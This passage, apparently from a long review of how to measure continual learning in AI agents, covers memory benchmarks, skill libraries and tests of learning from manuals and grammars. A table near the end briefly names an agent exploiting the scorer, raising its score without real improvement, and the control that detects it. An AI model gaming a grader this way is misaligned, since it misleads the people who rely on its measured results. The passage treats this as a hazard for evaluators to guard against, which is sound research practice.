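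In the two tasks with the clearest curves, remembering data is nearly enough to produce the gains. The sales agent can see only the past year of one shop's sales, because the fictional retailer deletes older files. An agent that saved those files can estimate growth from several years of data, while a copy with its memory erased has only one. This counts as learning under the definition used here, since the accumulated state improves the results, but a script that copied each file into a folder would provide much of the same advantage. Poker and Cohort Studies require the agent to infer a rule from scattered evidence, and the gains on those tasks are small or negative.

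A poor record of past hands can be worse than none. Over 120 poker hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) with its memory wiped, 340 with its full history and 115 with its notepad. It may have written down a reading of one opponent and applied it to the next, though the totals can't show this. Gemini 3 Flash did worse with its full history, winning 95 big blinds compared with 197 without memory. Across all 12 systems and six tasks, 16 of the 72 gains are negative, all in poker, Cohort Studies and bug fixing.

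### Stability and plasticity

Two agents with the same average gain may differ in stability, the ability to reuse old lessons after conditions change, and plasticity, the ability to adapt to the new conditions. These abilities can conflict, because an agent that relies heavily on its notes will be slow to replace them, and one that rewrites its notes after every unexpected result will lose good lessons.

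Asawa and colleagues split the gain at the points where a task moves from one stage to the next. On the first instance of a new stage, the agent has seen nothing of the new conditions and can draw only on older experience, so any gain there counts as stability. Gain on all later instances counts as plasticity. Let *f* be the share of instances that come first in their stage, and let the subscripts "first" and "rest" mark averages over the two groups. With the notation used earlier (*A* for the score with memory, *B* for the wiped score, *M* for the maximum),

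stability = f · (A_first − B_first) / (M − B̄)

plasticity = (1 − f) · (A_rest − B_rest) / (M − B̄)

and the two add up to the normalised gain.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning of the 12 systems, but it adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full history, had almost no stability. Asawa and colleagues take this to mean that these systems gained from repeated exposure to the same conditions and lost information when the conditions changed. The contrast between the notepad and full history is plausible, because a notepad leads the model to condense its experience into general points, while a full history gives it plenty of recent detail.

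The measurement behind it is weak, though. If each stage in the benchmark's schedules counts separately, only 20 of the 301 instances come first in their stage. Six of these open a task, when the agent has no experience and the gain should be zero, so stability depends on the other 14. In the database task, it depends only on question 21. Because the formula weights each group by its size, even complete failure on that question would hardly affect the total. If an agent scored 0 on it and its wiped copy scored 1, with a headroom of 0.8, stability would be about −3%.

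One published example, with stabilities of 13.5% for Opus 4.7 and 9% for Codex in the spectrum task, doesn't fit the formula either. Three first scans out of 90 could contribute at most 4.3%, even if the agent went from a score of zero to a perfect score on all three, so these figures must use some other scaling.

The split also counts much of what most people would call retention as plasticity. In one published run of Cohort Studies, the fifteenth dataset lacked the variables that define 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had recorded some of these variables. The agent decided that the groups "don't apply here" and gave all 28 the same survival figures, which scored almost nothing. The agent failed to use old evidence, but because the dataset was the third in its stage, the formula counts the loss against plasticity, and the paper describes it as a plasticity failure.

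An experimenter could separate retention from updating better by labelling each question according to whether the database migration changed the facts it depends on, instead of relying on the question's position. The gain on questions about facts that still hold, such as which column marks verified purchases in Electronics, measures retention. The gain on questions about facts that have changed, such as where the current Electronics prices are, measures whether the agent has updated. Each group could have ten or more questions, where the present method has one.

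### Holding on to a false belief

Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly stick to early, incorrect beliefs and struggle to revise them even after feedback that their answers are wrong. They don't report how often this happens, so it is best treated as an observation from reading runs.

In the database task, the old price query still runs after the migration, so an agent that trusts its notes can do worse than a copy whose memory has been wiped. The copy has to look at the table first, so it at least sees both price columns. Each earlier success with the old column makes the agent with notes less likely to check.

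All 12 systems nevertheless had a positive gain on the database task as a whole, from 2.4 to 13.9 points out of 40. Correct beliefs helped them more than false ones hurt them. The total mixes questions from before and after the migration, so a large gain on the first 20 questions could hide a loss on the last 20. Publishing the two halves separately would show whether this happened, as would counting how often each agent still queries the old column after question 20.

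Agents can also revise their conclusions too easily. The sales forecaster described earlier reversed its conclusion about one product's growth after a tiny drop in its score. Agents may cling to facts they have written down as settled and overreact to numbers they can't explain, but nobody has tested that. Telling an agent to trust its notes less might make it cling less but overreact more.

### Whether a library of skills adds anything

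Many commercial harnesses now let agents store skills, and *ContinualSkillBench* measures what an agent gains by writing its own skills. Each of its five task streams covers one field: law, finance, healthcare, office work or mathematics. Three models worked through the streams, once with their history and skills wiped before every task and once with both carried forward.

Among tasks that produced a valid output under both conditions, carrying experience forward raised the score in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, by 0.078 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Healthcare improved most, by 0.149. Over all tasks, the score rose in 13 of the 15 combinations. The published tables don't include the spread between runs, so the differences between fields are uncertain, but a rise in nearly every combination is unlikely to be luck.

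The researchers then ran two of the models on three of the fields in another condition, in which the agent kept its history and feedback but could not write skills. The average score was 0.469 with everything wiped, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history plus a skill library, so adding the library did not raise the average. The library did help on tasks with one exact answer, where it scored higher than history alone in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended tasks marked against a list of criteria, history alone scored higher in five of six. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) also found that learned skills help on tasks with a clear, reusable workflow and sometimes hurt performance on open-ended ones.

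Some of these gains may come from shallow lessons. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent's accuracy on exact-answer healthcare questions rose from 32% to 86%, with or without the skill library. A jump that large could mean that the feedback taught the agent what answer format the grader accepts, which is useful but isn't medical skill. Grading the wiped agent's answers by hand would show how many were right but in the wrong format.

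The size of an agent's skill library is also a poor sign of learning. GPT-4o, the weakest model, stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o kept writing narrow procedures for single tasks instead of merging them.

### Streams that mix unrelated work

Yan and colleagues tested how well agent memory works across a mix of different tasks. They took 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks, including bug fixing, web research, academic questions and customer service, and arranged them in three ways. In the isolated arrangement, the agent starts each benchmark with an empty memory. In the sequential one, it works through the six benchmarks in a fixed order and keeps its memory throughout. In the interleaved one, tasks from all six arrive in random order. They tested each arrangement with five memory methods and three models, and averaged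 each result over three shuffles.

These are the average success rates for GPT-5.4 with four of the methods. Without any memory it scored 45.8%.

| Method | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem (linked notes, retrieved when relevant) | 47.7 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| ACE (a playbook kept in context) | 47.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
| ReasoningBank (lessons from successes and failures) | 44.2 | 44.4 | 45.4 |
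| AutoSkill (a skill library) | 42.8 | 43.7 | 43.9 |

Most of these scores are lower than the score without memory. Across all models and methods, Yan and colleagues found the isolated arrangement the most reliable, and the interleaved one generally did better than the sequential one. The weakest model did worse when it kept experience, and a mid-strength model gained more than a stronger one. They recommend methods that put everything in context for work in a single field and methods that retrieve selectively for mixed work. The figures for ACE and A-Mem fit that advice. A playbook that is always in context gives a customer-service agent advice about debugging, which takes up space even if it does no harm.

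I would not rely on the size of the differences. A-Mem's best result beats the score without memory by 4.6 points, but 4.3 of those points come from one benchmark, Tau2, in which the agent handles telecoms customers. A-Mem's score on Tau2 rose from 50% to 76%, with a spread of ±21.6 points across the three shuffles. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several apps, all four methods lowered the score in every arrangement.

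The design also makes learning unlikely. Asawa and colleagues argue that standard benchmark items share little that an agent doesn't already know, and here the agent never finds out whether its answer was right. The near-zero gains therefore don't contradict the positive ones in *ContinualSkillBench*, where the tasks overlap more and the agent gets feedback. The results do show that a memory method can lower scores when it has little useful information to add, which matters when deciding whether to use one for all of an agent's work.

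### Sequences modelled on a job

LifelongAgentBench (2025) builds its sequences from database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks that draw on shared skills. Later benchmarks are closer to ordinary office work. In *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the agent plays a company intern who attends meetings, audits transactions and asks colleagues for missing information. The paper's benchmark, Trainee-Bench, generates its tasks from 181 templates with new names, files and figures each time, so the agent can reuse a remembered method but not a remembered answer. The agent receives written feedback at each checkpoint.

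Fu and colleagues conclude that current agents are weak in such settings, especially at active exploration and continual learning. The best of the ten models in their main comparison, GLM-5, completed 45% of tasks. A completion rate like this mostly measures how capable the agent is.

The same caution applies to *Continual Learning Exam*, the largest of these sequences. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 47.7% of its 600 levels, the best result of any combination of harness and model. Six models ran in two open-source harnesses, averaging 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may manage memory better, or it may be a better harness for single tasks. The benchmark's team points out that a matched run, with the harness reset to its starting knowledge before each task, would show how much the retained knowledge contributes, but it hasn't reported one. We therefore can't yet tell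 from these results how much any of the agents learned from one task to the next.

### Improving the harness more than once

Some developers use an optimiser instead of changing the agent's memory. An optimiser is a program that repeatedly rewrites the agent's instructions or harness and keeps the versions that score best on a set of tasks. Developers usually report the improvement after one round of optimisation. In deployment, new tasks keep arriving, so it matters whether a second round builds on the first.

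A two-phase test on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, compared three optimisers with the same budget. All three improved the agent in the first phase. On the new tasks that followed, GEPA's agent did worse than the original. Meta Harness's agent did well on them but didn't improve further when the optimiser received a second budget. Only the third method, which includes regression control to guard against changes that undo earlier gains, produced an agent that did well on the new tasks and kept improving. Its average pass rate over the whole test was 76.4%, against 66.0% for GEPA, 64.6% for Meta Harness and 58.7% for the original agent.

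The GEPA result shows that testing improvement on a fixed set of tasks is risky, because an optimiser can fit an agent so closely to those tasks that it becomes worse at others. The evidence that regression control made the difference is weaker, because the three methods also differ in other ways. Running the winning method without that control would test this directly. Two phases are also the minimum needed to show compounding.

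### How order and difficulty create or hide learning

Uneven difficulty can distort raw scores in either direction, depending on the order of the items. In the spectrum task, more transmitters become active in the later stages, so an agent that only copies down what it hears may well score higher towards the end. *ContinualSkillBench* orders its items from easy to hard, which biases raw scores the other way and could hide learning.

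Subtracting the wiped copy's score removes most of this effect but not all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent learns one lesson on the first item and nothing afterwards, and that this lesson always recovers half the points the agent would otherwise lose. On easy early items, where the wiped copy scores 0.9, the gain is 0.05. On hard late items, where it scores 0.3, the gain is 0.35. The gain rises sevenfold, as though the agent had kept learning. Dividing each gain by the points the wiped copy lost on that item gives 50% throughout, which correctly reflects a single lesson.

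A more thorough remedy is to change the order between runs. With four blocks of tasks, four runs are enough for each block to appear once in every position, so differences in difficulty between blocks no longer affect the average score at each position. In the sequential arrangement of Yan and colleagues, the six benchmarks always come in the same order, with Tau2 last. Nobody can tell whether a change in the Tau2 score comes from the 250 tasks before it or from the kind of task that came just before. Where the order has to stay fixed, as with a migration or a chain of assignments, the wiped copy's score on each item is the best available measure of its difficulty.

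Designers may also overestimate how much a carefully planned task order helps. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges its tasks so that earlier ones should prepare the agent for later ones. The researchers used a language model to judge the overlap and found that the five preceding tasks covered only 25.7% of the core skills a task needed, compared with 20.4% in a random order.

### From tens of items to months of work

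Sequences of 12 to 120 items can show whether an agent keeps a fact and uses it dozens of problems later, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would keep improving for months. In the sales task, the best system did most of its learning by the third of 12 forecasts. A person's improvement over half a year depends partly on knowledge that no short sequence contains, such as which customers always change their minds or what breaks every quarter.

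Conditions also change more often in a long job. The database task has one migration, but a company's systems may change many times over several months, and an agent's notes will fill up with outdated facts. A system that recovers from one change may still fail after the tenth, when its notes contradict one another. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are shorter than the deployments people care about, and explain that longer ones would cost more and be harder to validate.

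The success of plain full history is the result least likely to hold in longer sequences. As with the game records described earlier, cost and context window size limit how long it can work. The model rereads the history at every step, so if each item adds the same amount of text, a sequence ten times as long requires about a hundred times as much reading. Caching reduces the cost of rereading but doesn't eliminate it. A memory system that seems unnecessary in a benchmark of 40 questions may be essential in one of 4,000.

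An experimenter could test this without waiting for months. They could let the agent discover a fact on the third item, make it useful again on the tenth, fiftieth and five-hundredth, and compare the agent each time with a copy whose memory has been wiped. They could also extend an existing sequence until the history no longer fits in the context window, and compare full history with memory systems before and after that point. If Mem0 or a notepad then overtakes the truncated history, the present ranking was a result of short sequences.

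## Testing whether an agent can master unfamiliar material from documentation

The agents in the previous section learned by working, but much of what a new employee needs is already written down in a manual, a rulebook or the reference pages of a software library. An agent that could master such a document would have far less to find out for itself. Amodei's argument that a model can simply read a codebase, which might take a person months to absorb, assumes that models can master written material this way. Testing this assumption takes some care, because an agent with the manual open can find the right passage, copy it and solve one problem after another without learning anything.

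### A basic procedure

The experimenter first needs a document whose content the model doesn't know, such as the manual for an invented programming language. Suppose the manual has 40 rules, including that division rounds up, lists start at position 1 and a loop includes its last value. Asking what 7 divided by 2 gives tests only whether the model can find one rule. Writing a program that averages every group of three neighbours in a list requires all three rules, and no passage in the manual describes that program.

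The experimenter then sets the same problems under several conditions:

| Condition | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| No document | what the model already knows or can guess |
| Whole document | how well the model uses the document, together with what it already knew |
| Document with one part removed, such as the examples | how much that part contributes |
| Document with some rules changed | whether the model follows the document or its habits |

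The benefit of the document is the agent's score with it minus its score without it. Removing part of the document also shortens the text, which may itself help the agent, so it is safer to replace that part with irrelevant text of the same length.

Problems that combine rules are harder for a dull reason as well as an interesting one. If a model applies each rule correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it solves a problem that needs *k* rules with probability

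pᵏ

If an agent applies each rule correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it will solve a problem that requires *k* rules with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.9, that is 73% for three rules and 35% for ten. A low score on complex problems may therefore reflect only occasional errors on individual rules. To test whether combining rules adds difficulty of its own, the experimenter can measure *p* on single-rule questions and check whether the agent scores below pᵏ on complex problems.

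### CL-bench

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, applies this idea on a large scale. A team from Tencent and Fudan University had experts write or assemble 500 documents with 1,899 tasks based on them. The documents include product manuals, game rules, the laws of a fictional country and tables of experimental data. Each document and its tasks took an expert about 20 hours to prepare. A typical input is about 10,000 tokens long, and the longest is 65,000.

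The experts made the material new by inventing some of it, altering real content (by changing a scientific definition or a technical specification, for example), and taking the rest from obscure or very recent sources. As a check, the team gave the model the tasks without the documents, and it solved fewer than 1% of them. This shows that the tasks depend on the documents, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is new. One criterion, for instance, requires a film's budget "as stated in Source 1", which a model can't satisfy without the source even if it knows the budget. The data are public, so the contamination check needs repeating for models trained since their release.

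Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 grades the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time when tested as graders, and human annotators found its verdicts on 100 sampled answers more than 90% accurate. GPT-5.1 could still be wrong on several answers in a hundred, which is a lot when the best model solves only 24% of tasks.

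GPT-5.1 scored highest at launch in February 2026, with 23.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 followed with 21.1%, and the average over ten models was 17.2%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Models did worst when they had to infer a law from data or work inside a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%. By May 2026, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks, GPT-5.4 led with 27.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 with 20.8%. Those scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so we can infer little from them about the best models of October.

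The same group's *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses group chats, personal notes and activity logs instead of professional documents. GPT-5.4 again did best, solving 19.3% of the 405 tasks. Scores fell as the input grew longer on CL-bench, but length made little difference on CL-bench Life, so the difficulty doesn't come only from reading long texts.

In both benchmarks, the model answers without tools and with the whole document in its context window. About half of the CL-bench tasks belong to a sequence, but later tasks build on the standard solutions to earlier ones, so the model can't benefit from having worked anything out itself. The scores therefore measure how well a model uses a document it has just read, not whether an agent would use it better after a day of working with it.

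### Near misses

A solving rate of 24% may understate how well models understand the documents. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If it had independently had a 76% chance of meeting each criterion, it would have solved only about 1% of tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Even so, it failed 281 tasks by missing a single criterion. In three-quarters of those cases, it had missed a local rule about how to answer, such as a required format, an order of steps or how to handle an exception.

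In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a model has to report anomalies in a stream of events. If an event number is missing, the document requires the log to contain the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model that notices the missing number but describes it in its own words fails the task. Of the criteria that test such rules, 77% can't be inferred from the user's question, but nearly all can be traced to the document.

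Zhong and colleagues tried to help the model with twelve methods for retrieving, reorganising or checking information, but none beat plain prompting by more than a point. This comparison is probably less precise than it looks, because the researchers seem to have run these methods on only a sample of the tasks. The smallest of the four task families has 199 tasks, yet all twelve scores in it are multiples of 1/33. If the sample had about 300 tasks in all, as the other scores suggest, chance alone could move a score by nearly five points.

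In their own method, the model lists every obligation it can find in the document, answers with the list in view, checks the answer against the list, and repairs any violations. On the full benchmark this raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. The particular rules on the list mattered, since a list made for a different task pushed the score below the baseline. General self-criticism with the same amount of computation did no better than plain prompting.

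The lists covered 94% of the criteria that test local rules, though the model never saw those criteria. It could evidently find the rules when told to look for them, but didn't reliably do so while answering. Adding that instruction to a harness recovers part of the loss. However, the model still failed 72% of the tasks with its list. The researchers also showed it sample lists from other tasks, which may have taught it what sort of detail the graders care about.

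### A grammar book for Kalamang

Testing a model on a single book predates CL-bench. Machine Translation from One Book, introduced by Tanzer and colleagues in 2023, tests whether a model can translate between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with virtually no written texts. The researchers put a linguist's published grammar of about 500 pages into the model's prompt and asked it to translate sentences it had never seen. Their results suggested that a model with a long enough context window could learn some of a language from a grammar book, much as a person might without a teacher or speakers to talk to. Google's Gemini team later repeated the test with its own models.

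*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) describes several weaknesses in the test. It had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy. The person who provided the human score may have kept learning from the test sentences, and in the Gemini version a non-fluent person rated both the model's translations and their own. Most importantly, a grammar contains both explanations of how the language works and example sentences with translations, and nobody had tested the two separately.

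### Explanations or examples

Aycock and colleagues separated the book's examples from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They measured the translations with chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with a reference. They merged the two test sets into one of 100 sentences.

| Contents of the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length (thousands of tokens) |
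|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81.3 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9.0 |
| Examples and word pairs from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18.3 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99.6 |

The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book, but a word list a ninth as long did better in both translation directions. Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the benefit comes from the examples. This holds for translation into English, because the examples alone match the whole book. The team found the same pattern in Nepali and Guarani, where the examples beat the whole book by up to 4 points.

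For translation into Kalamang, the measured value of the book's explanations depends on the comparison. The model scores 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the plain examples, though a difference of that size on 100 sentences is uncertain. The paper's figure of 0.7 points comes from comparing the book with glossed examples, which label each part of a word. The gloss for *sorat*, for example, separates *sor* (fish) from an ending that marks the object of the sentence. Because glosses are themselves a compact form of grammatical explanation, a fairer summary is that the model gained little from prose about grammar once it had labelled examples.

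The researchers also tried tasks that depend more directly on grammar, such as telling a correct Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged. On this task, a list of standard facts about the language, such as its word order, helped up to 8 points more than the whole book. The form of a document can therefore matter as much as its content. The grammar was written for linguists, and a poor result with it doesn't imply that a model would do badly with a textbook. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, and a current model that reasons before answering may learn more from the explanations.

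According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), Hus and Anastasopoulos later extended the method to 16 languages. A dictionary plus a full grammar gave almost usable translations into English, with chrF++ scores of 25 to 55, for languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes a 2025 dataset that pairs individual rules with relevant sentences, whose creators found that models have trouble identifying the rule that applies and struggle with complex rules even when given the right one. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) treats using such material as a skill, and trains a model to make better use of the dictionaries, grammars and examples in its prompt.

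*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) probably has the cleanest design for the original question. It replaces the book with a formal grammar that generates matching sentences in two languages, so the experimenter can give the model rules without examples, make the rules as complex as desired and generate enough test sentences for reliable statistics. This design is less realistic, since no natural language is as tidy as a formal grammar.

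### Agents in unfamiliar programming languages

Knowledge of a programming language is easier to test than knowledge of a human one, because a program passes or fails its tests. Programming languages also suit agents, which can run their code and read the errors. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, had six coding agents work in four languages that programmers invented as curiosities. In Brainfuck, for instance, a program consists of single-character commands that move a pointer and change numbers in memory.

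Each of the six agents worked through 80 short problems per language in one continuous session. It could run its code locally without limit and submit three times per problem, learning only how many of the six hidden tests it had passed. The problems, such as sorting a list, would be trivial in Python. The average share solved across the four languages was 99.7% for GPT-5.4, 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. The same six agents scored less than 7 points apart on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

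The two best agents often avoided writing the strange language at all. In one case, Opus wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, failed the hidden tests, and then wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, which passed. When the researchers prohibited such generators, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. They then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents, either as written advice or as advice plus a small library of working Python code, without solutions to any of the problems:

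| Agent and language | Unaided | With written advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

As with the grammar book, most of the gain came from concrete material rather than prose. But a library does some of the work for the agent, so the jump from 12 to 64 doesn't mean that Sonnet learned Brainfuck. Removing the library after 40 problems would test whether it had, since an agent that understood the library could write its own version.

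The study is better evidence of how well agents adapt to a language than of how well they learn one from a manual. All four languages are public, so they were probably in the models' training data, which may partly explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect score. Agents also keep their helper files from one problem to the next, so separating initial skill from learning would require a control in which those files are deleted between problems.

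*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) is closer to a documentation test. Its agent learns Cangjie, a programming language unfamiliar to models, by exploring the documentation and checking its code in the execution environment. It did significantly better than models trained further on the language and models that were only given retrieved passages. The method assumes well-organised documentation and informative error messages. The agent had both, so its success can't be credited to the documentation alone.

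### Libraries that changed after training

Software libraries provide a steady supply of unfamiliar documentation, because their developers keep changing them after a model's training ends. *Generative Compilation* (2026) started with the 100 most downloaded Rust packages that had a new version in the previous six months. A coding agent discarded those whose public functions hadn't changed, then wrote programs that need the changed functions. After a manual check, 30 programs remained. The researchers removed the relevant parts, leaving the tested model about six functions to write per program.

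*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) starts from release notes instead, and collects the official documentation of each changed function. The researchers then check by hand that the documentation is complete and unambiguous. This step is worth copying because a model may otherwise fail on documentation that a person couldn't work from either.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) found that adding the correct reference text to the prompt raised function-call accuracy by 10 to 20 points across models, but naming the required library version made no measurable difference. So the models could use the right information when they had it, but couldn't recall the right version from memory. This was a single-step test without tools. An agent with a terminal could read the installed library's code, so the documentation might help it less.

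### Taking the document away

All of these tests leave the document within reach. The most direct check for mastery is to let the agent study and use it, then delete it and set new problems. Two more scores, one from an agent that keeps the document and one from an agent that never had it, turn the result into a share:

retention = (score after removal − score without the document) / (score with the document − score without it)

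If an agent scores 70% with the manual, 10% without it and 40% after losing it, it has retained half of the benefit.

To test what an agent has learned from a manual, the experimenter should start a new session that has only the agent's notes, because deleting the manual doesn't remove the text already in the context window. The notes should be limited to perhaps a twentieth of the manual's length so that the agent can't copy it out. The agent should know from the start whether it will lose the manual, because this affects how carefully it takes notes.

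The CL-bench trial without documents differs from this test because the model had never read them. None of the results above comes from an agent that studied a document for hours and then lost access to it. I also think mastery involves more than retention. Good engineers often look things up, and an agent that keeps a short index of where to look may be more useful than one that memorises half the manual.

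### Changing the rules

Changing a rule can reveal where an agent's answer came from, if each possible source leads to a different answer. Suppose most programming languages give 3 for 7 divided by 2. In the first edition of the invented language's manual, division rounds up, which gives 4, and in a later edition it keeps the fraction, which gives 3.5. After the new edition arrives, an agent that answers 3 is relying on its training, one that answers 4 is relying on old notes, and one that answers 3.5 has read the new text. Some problems should depend on unchanged rules, because otherwise an agent that discards all its notes would look ideal.

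*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) changes a small C-like language in two ways. One swaps the meanings of familiar operators. The other replaces familiar keywords and operators with characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script, which removes misleading associations but leaves the rules intact. Comparing a model's results on the two versions shows whether it fails because the rules are new or because its prior associations with the symbols interfere.

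A model's habits seem to interfere in subtle ways when it works from new documentation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) gave a model altered versions of the grammar for a widely used cryptographic format and asked for scripts that follow them. Of the 1,500 scripts, 99.8% worked, but only 262 (17.5%) implemented the altered grammar correctly. The model ignored the change and produced the ordinary format in 1.1% of the scripts. In another 18%, it followed some of the changes and dropped others for no apparent reason. A test that checks only whether the model noticed the change would have missed these partial failures.

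The 17.5% understates the model's ability, however, because some of the altered grammars contradicted themselves. In those cases the model dropped one of the conflicting requirements without saying so. Experimenters who alter a document should therefore check that it is still possible to meet all its requirements.

These studies examine individual scripts or answers. The closest example in a longer run is the migration in Continual Learning Bench's database task, but agents discover that change by querying the database and have no manual to reread.

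### Counting lookups

An agent that is learning a manual should need to open it less and less often. Even a perfect learner's lookups won't fall to zero at once, though, because new problems need rules it hasn't met. If each problem draws 4 of the manual's 40 rules at random, the expected number of unfamiliar rules on problem *n* is

4 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

An agent that remembers everything it has looked up would need 4 lookups on the first problem and, on average, about 1.5 on the tenth and 0.5 on the twentieth. An agent that remembers nothing would need 4 every time. Plotting an agent's actual lookups against these two baselines shows how much of the possible reduction in lookups it achieves.

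An agent may look things up in the manual less often for reasons other than learning. It may have grown careless, so the number of lookups means little without a measure of accuracy. The manual's text may also still be in the context window, where the agent can reread it without a logged lookup. A rise in lookups after each compaction would suggest this. Or the agent may find the rule in its record of an earlier problem, which is retrieval from its own experience and needs a separate control.

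Logs of this kind are easy to collect. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) used them to study how coding agents handle technical documents, and found that reading one mostly led to more reading and reasoning. The agents also wrote documentation 0.87 times as often as they consulted it, so a count should separate the original manual from pages the agent wrote. Sharma and colleagues logged every command in their sessions of 80 problems, so they could similarly count interpreter calls per problem. In much longer runs, Epoch AI could count how often its agents reopen the Earthborne Rangers rulebook in the first and the tenth playthrough.

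### Questions the document does not answer

Lookup also fails when no passage contains the answer. *CLBench-V* (2026), which uses images and scanned pages as well as text, sorts its tasks into three levels that make a useful template. The first level requires the model to find evidence in the material, the second to apply new information from it, and the third to learn new knowledge and transfer it. An experimenter who writes all three kinds of question about one manual can see at which level an agent fails. If it fails at the first, its problem is reading, so its results on the harder questions don't measure mastery.

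Some questions should cover cases the manual doesn't address, such as what happens when two rules conflict. An agent with an interpreter can find out by experiment, and a good one will recognise that it needs to. Sharma and colleagues' agents experimented a great deal in this way. When the researchers raised the limit on local runs, Opus solved more problems, but Haiku stayed near the floor at every limit, so its problem was not a lack of opportunities to test its ideas.

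A single long run could combine these controls. An agent would first work through 30 problems using an interpreter and the manual for an invented language. The experimenter would then make four copies of the agent. The first continues unchanged, the second loses the manual, the third receives a manual with five changed rules, and the fourth keeps the manual but loses its notes and context. All four then attempt the same 30 new problems, a third of which need rules that did not come up before. The first copy's lead over the fourth measures what the agent learned from the earlier work beyond what it can get by rereading the manual. The second and third copies show how well it copes without the manual and with a revised one.

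## Ruling out retrieval, prompting and other explanations

Suppose an experimenter makes the four copies just described, and the copy that keeps its notes beats the one that lost them. The notes evidently helped, but the comparison doesn't show which part of them mattered. They may contain a rule that the agent worked out, or the full solution to a problem very like the next one. They may also contain only a reminder about the output format, which the experimenter could have put in the prompt. Each rival explanation makes a prediction that an experimenter can test:

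| Rival explanation | What it predicts | The control that tells |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered prior knowledge | The gain disappears on invented material, and when a fact changes the agent gives the familiar answer | Ask for the facts beforehand without tools, then change some of them |
| More tries | The best score rises while the average attempt stays level | Compare with the best of several independent restarts, or average every attempt |
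| Reuse of a stored answer | The gain appears only on problems that closely resemble earlier ones | Score problems with and without a close precedent separately, or delete the nearest precedent |
| A better prompt | A few general instructions, or notes from an unrelated task, help as much | Give the wiped copy the best general prompt available |
| A better harness | The system scores higher from the first problem, before it has any experience | Run both copies in the same harness and check the gain on the first problem |
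| More tokens spent | The wiped copy catches up when it may think or act for longer | Give both copies the same token limit and report what each used |
| Exploitation of the scorer | The score rises, but a second, hidden test shows no improvement | Score with tests the agent never meets, and read its transcripts and notes |

Prompting is hard to separate from learning because an agent may have learned the reminder from experience. If it failed three problems because it put the answer in the wrong place, then wrote itself a note, its later success meets the definition of learning used here. But a user could get the same benefit by adding one sentence to the instructions, so this gain is weak evidence of what the agent could learn over a month.

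*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends holding the model, the task, the context budget, the retrieval budget and the computation fixed, and varying only the state that comes from experience. Equal budgets are hard to arrange, because an agent with a long history reads far more text at every step than a copy whose memory has been wiped, and usually takes fewer steps. I would give both agents the same limit on the tokens they write, and report how many tokens each one reads.

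### Fetching a case or applying a rule

Reuse of stored answers deserves the most attention, because many memory systems work by fetching past cases. The database task described earlier shows how this differs from learning a rule. Only Electronics stores its prices in cents. Suppose an agent has answered a question about the average price of headphones, and its memory holds the query, which divides by 100.

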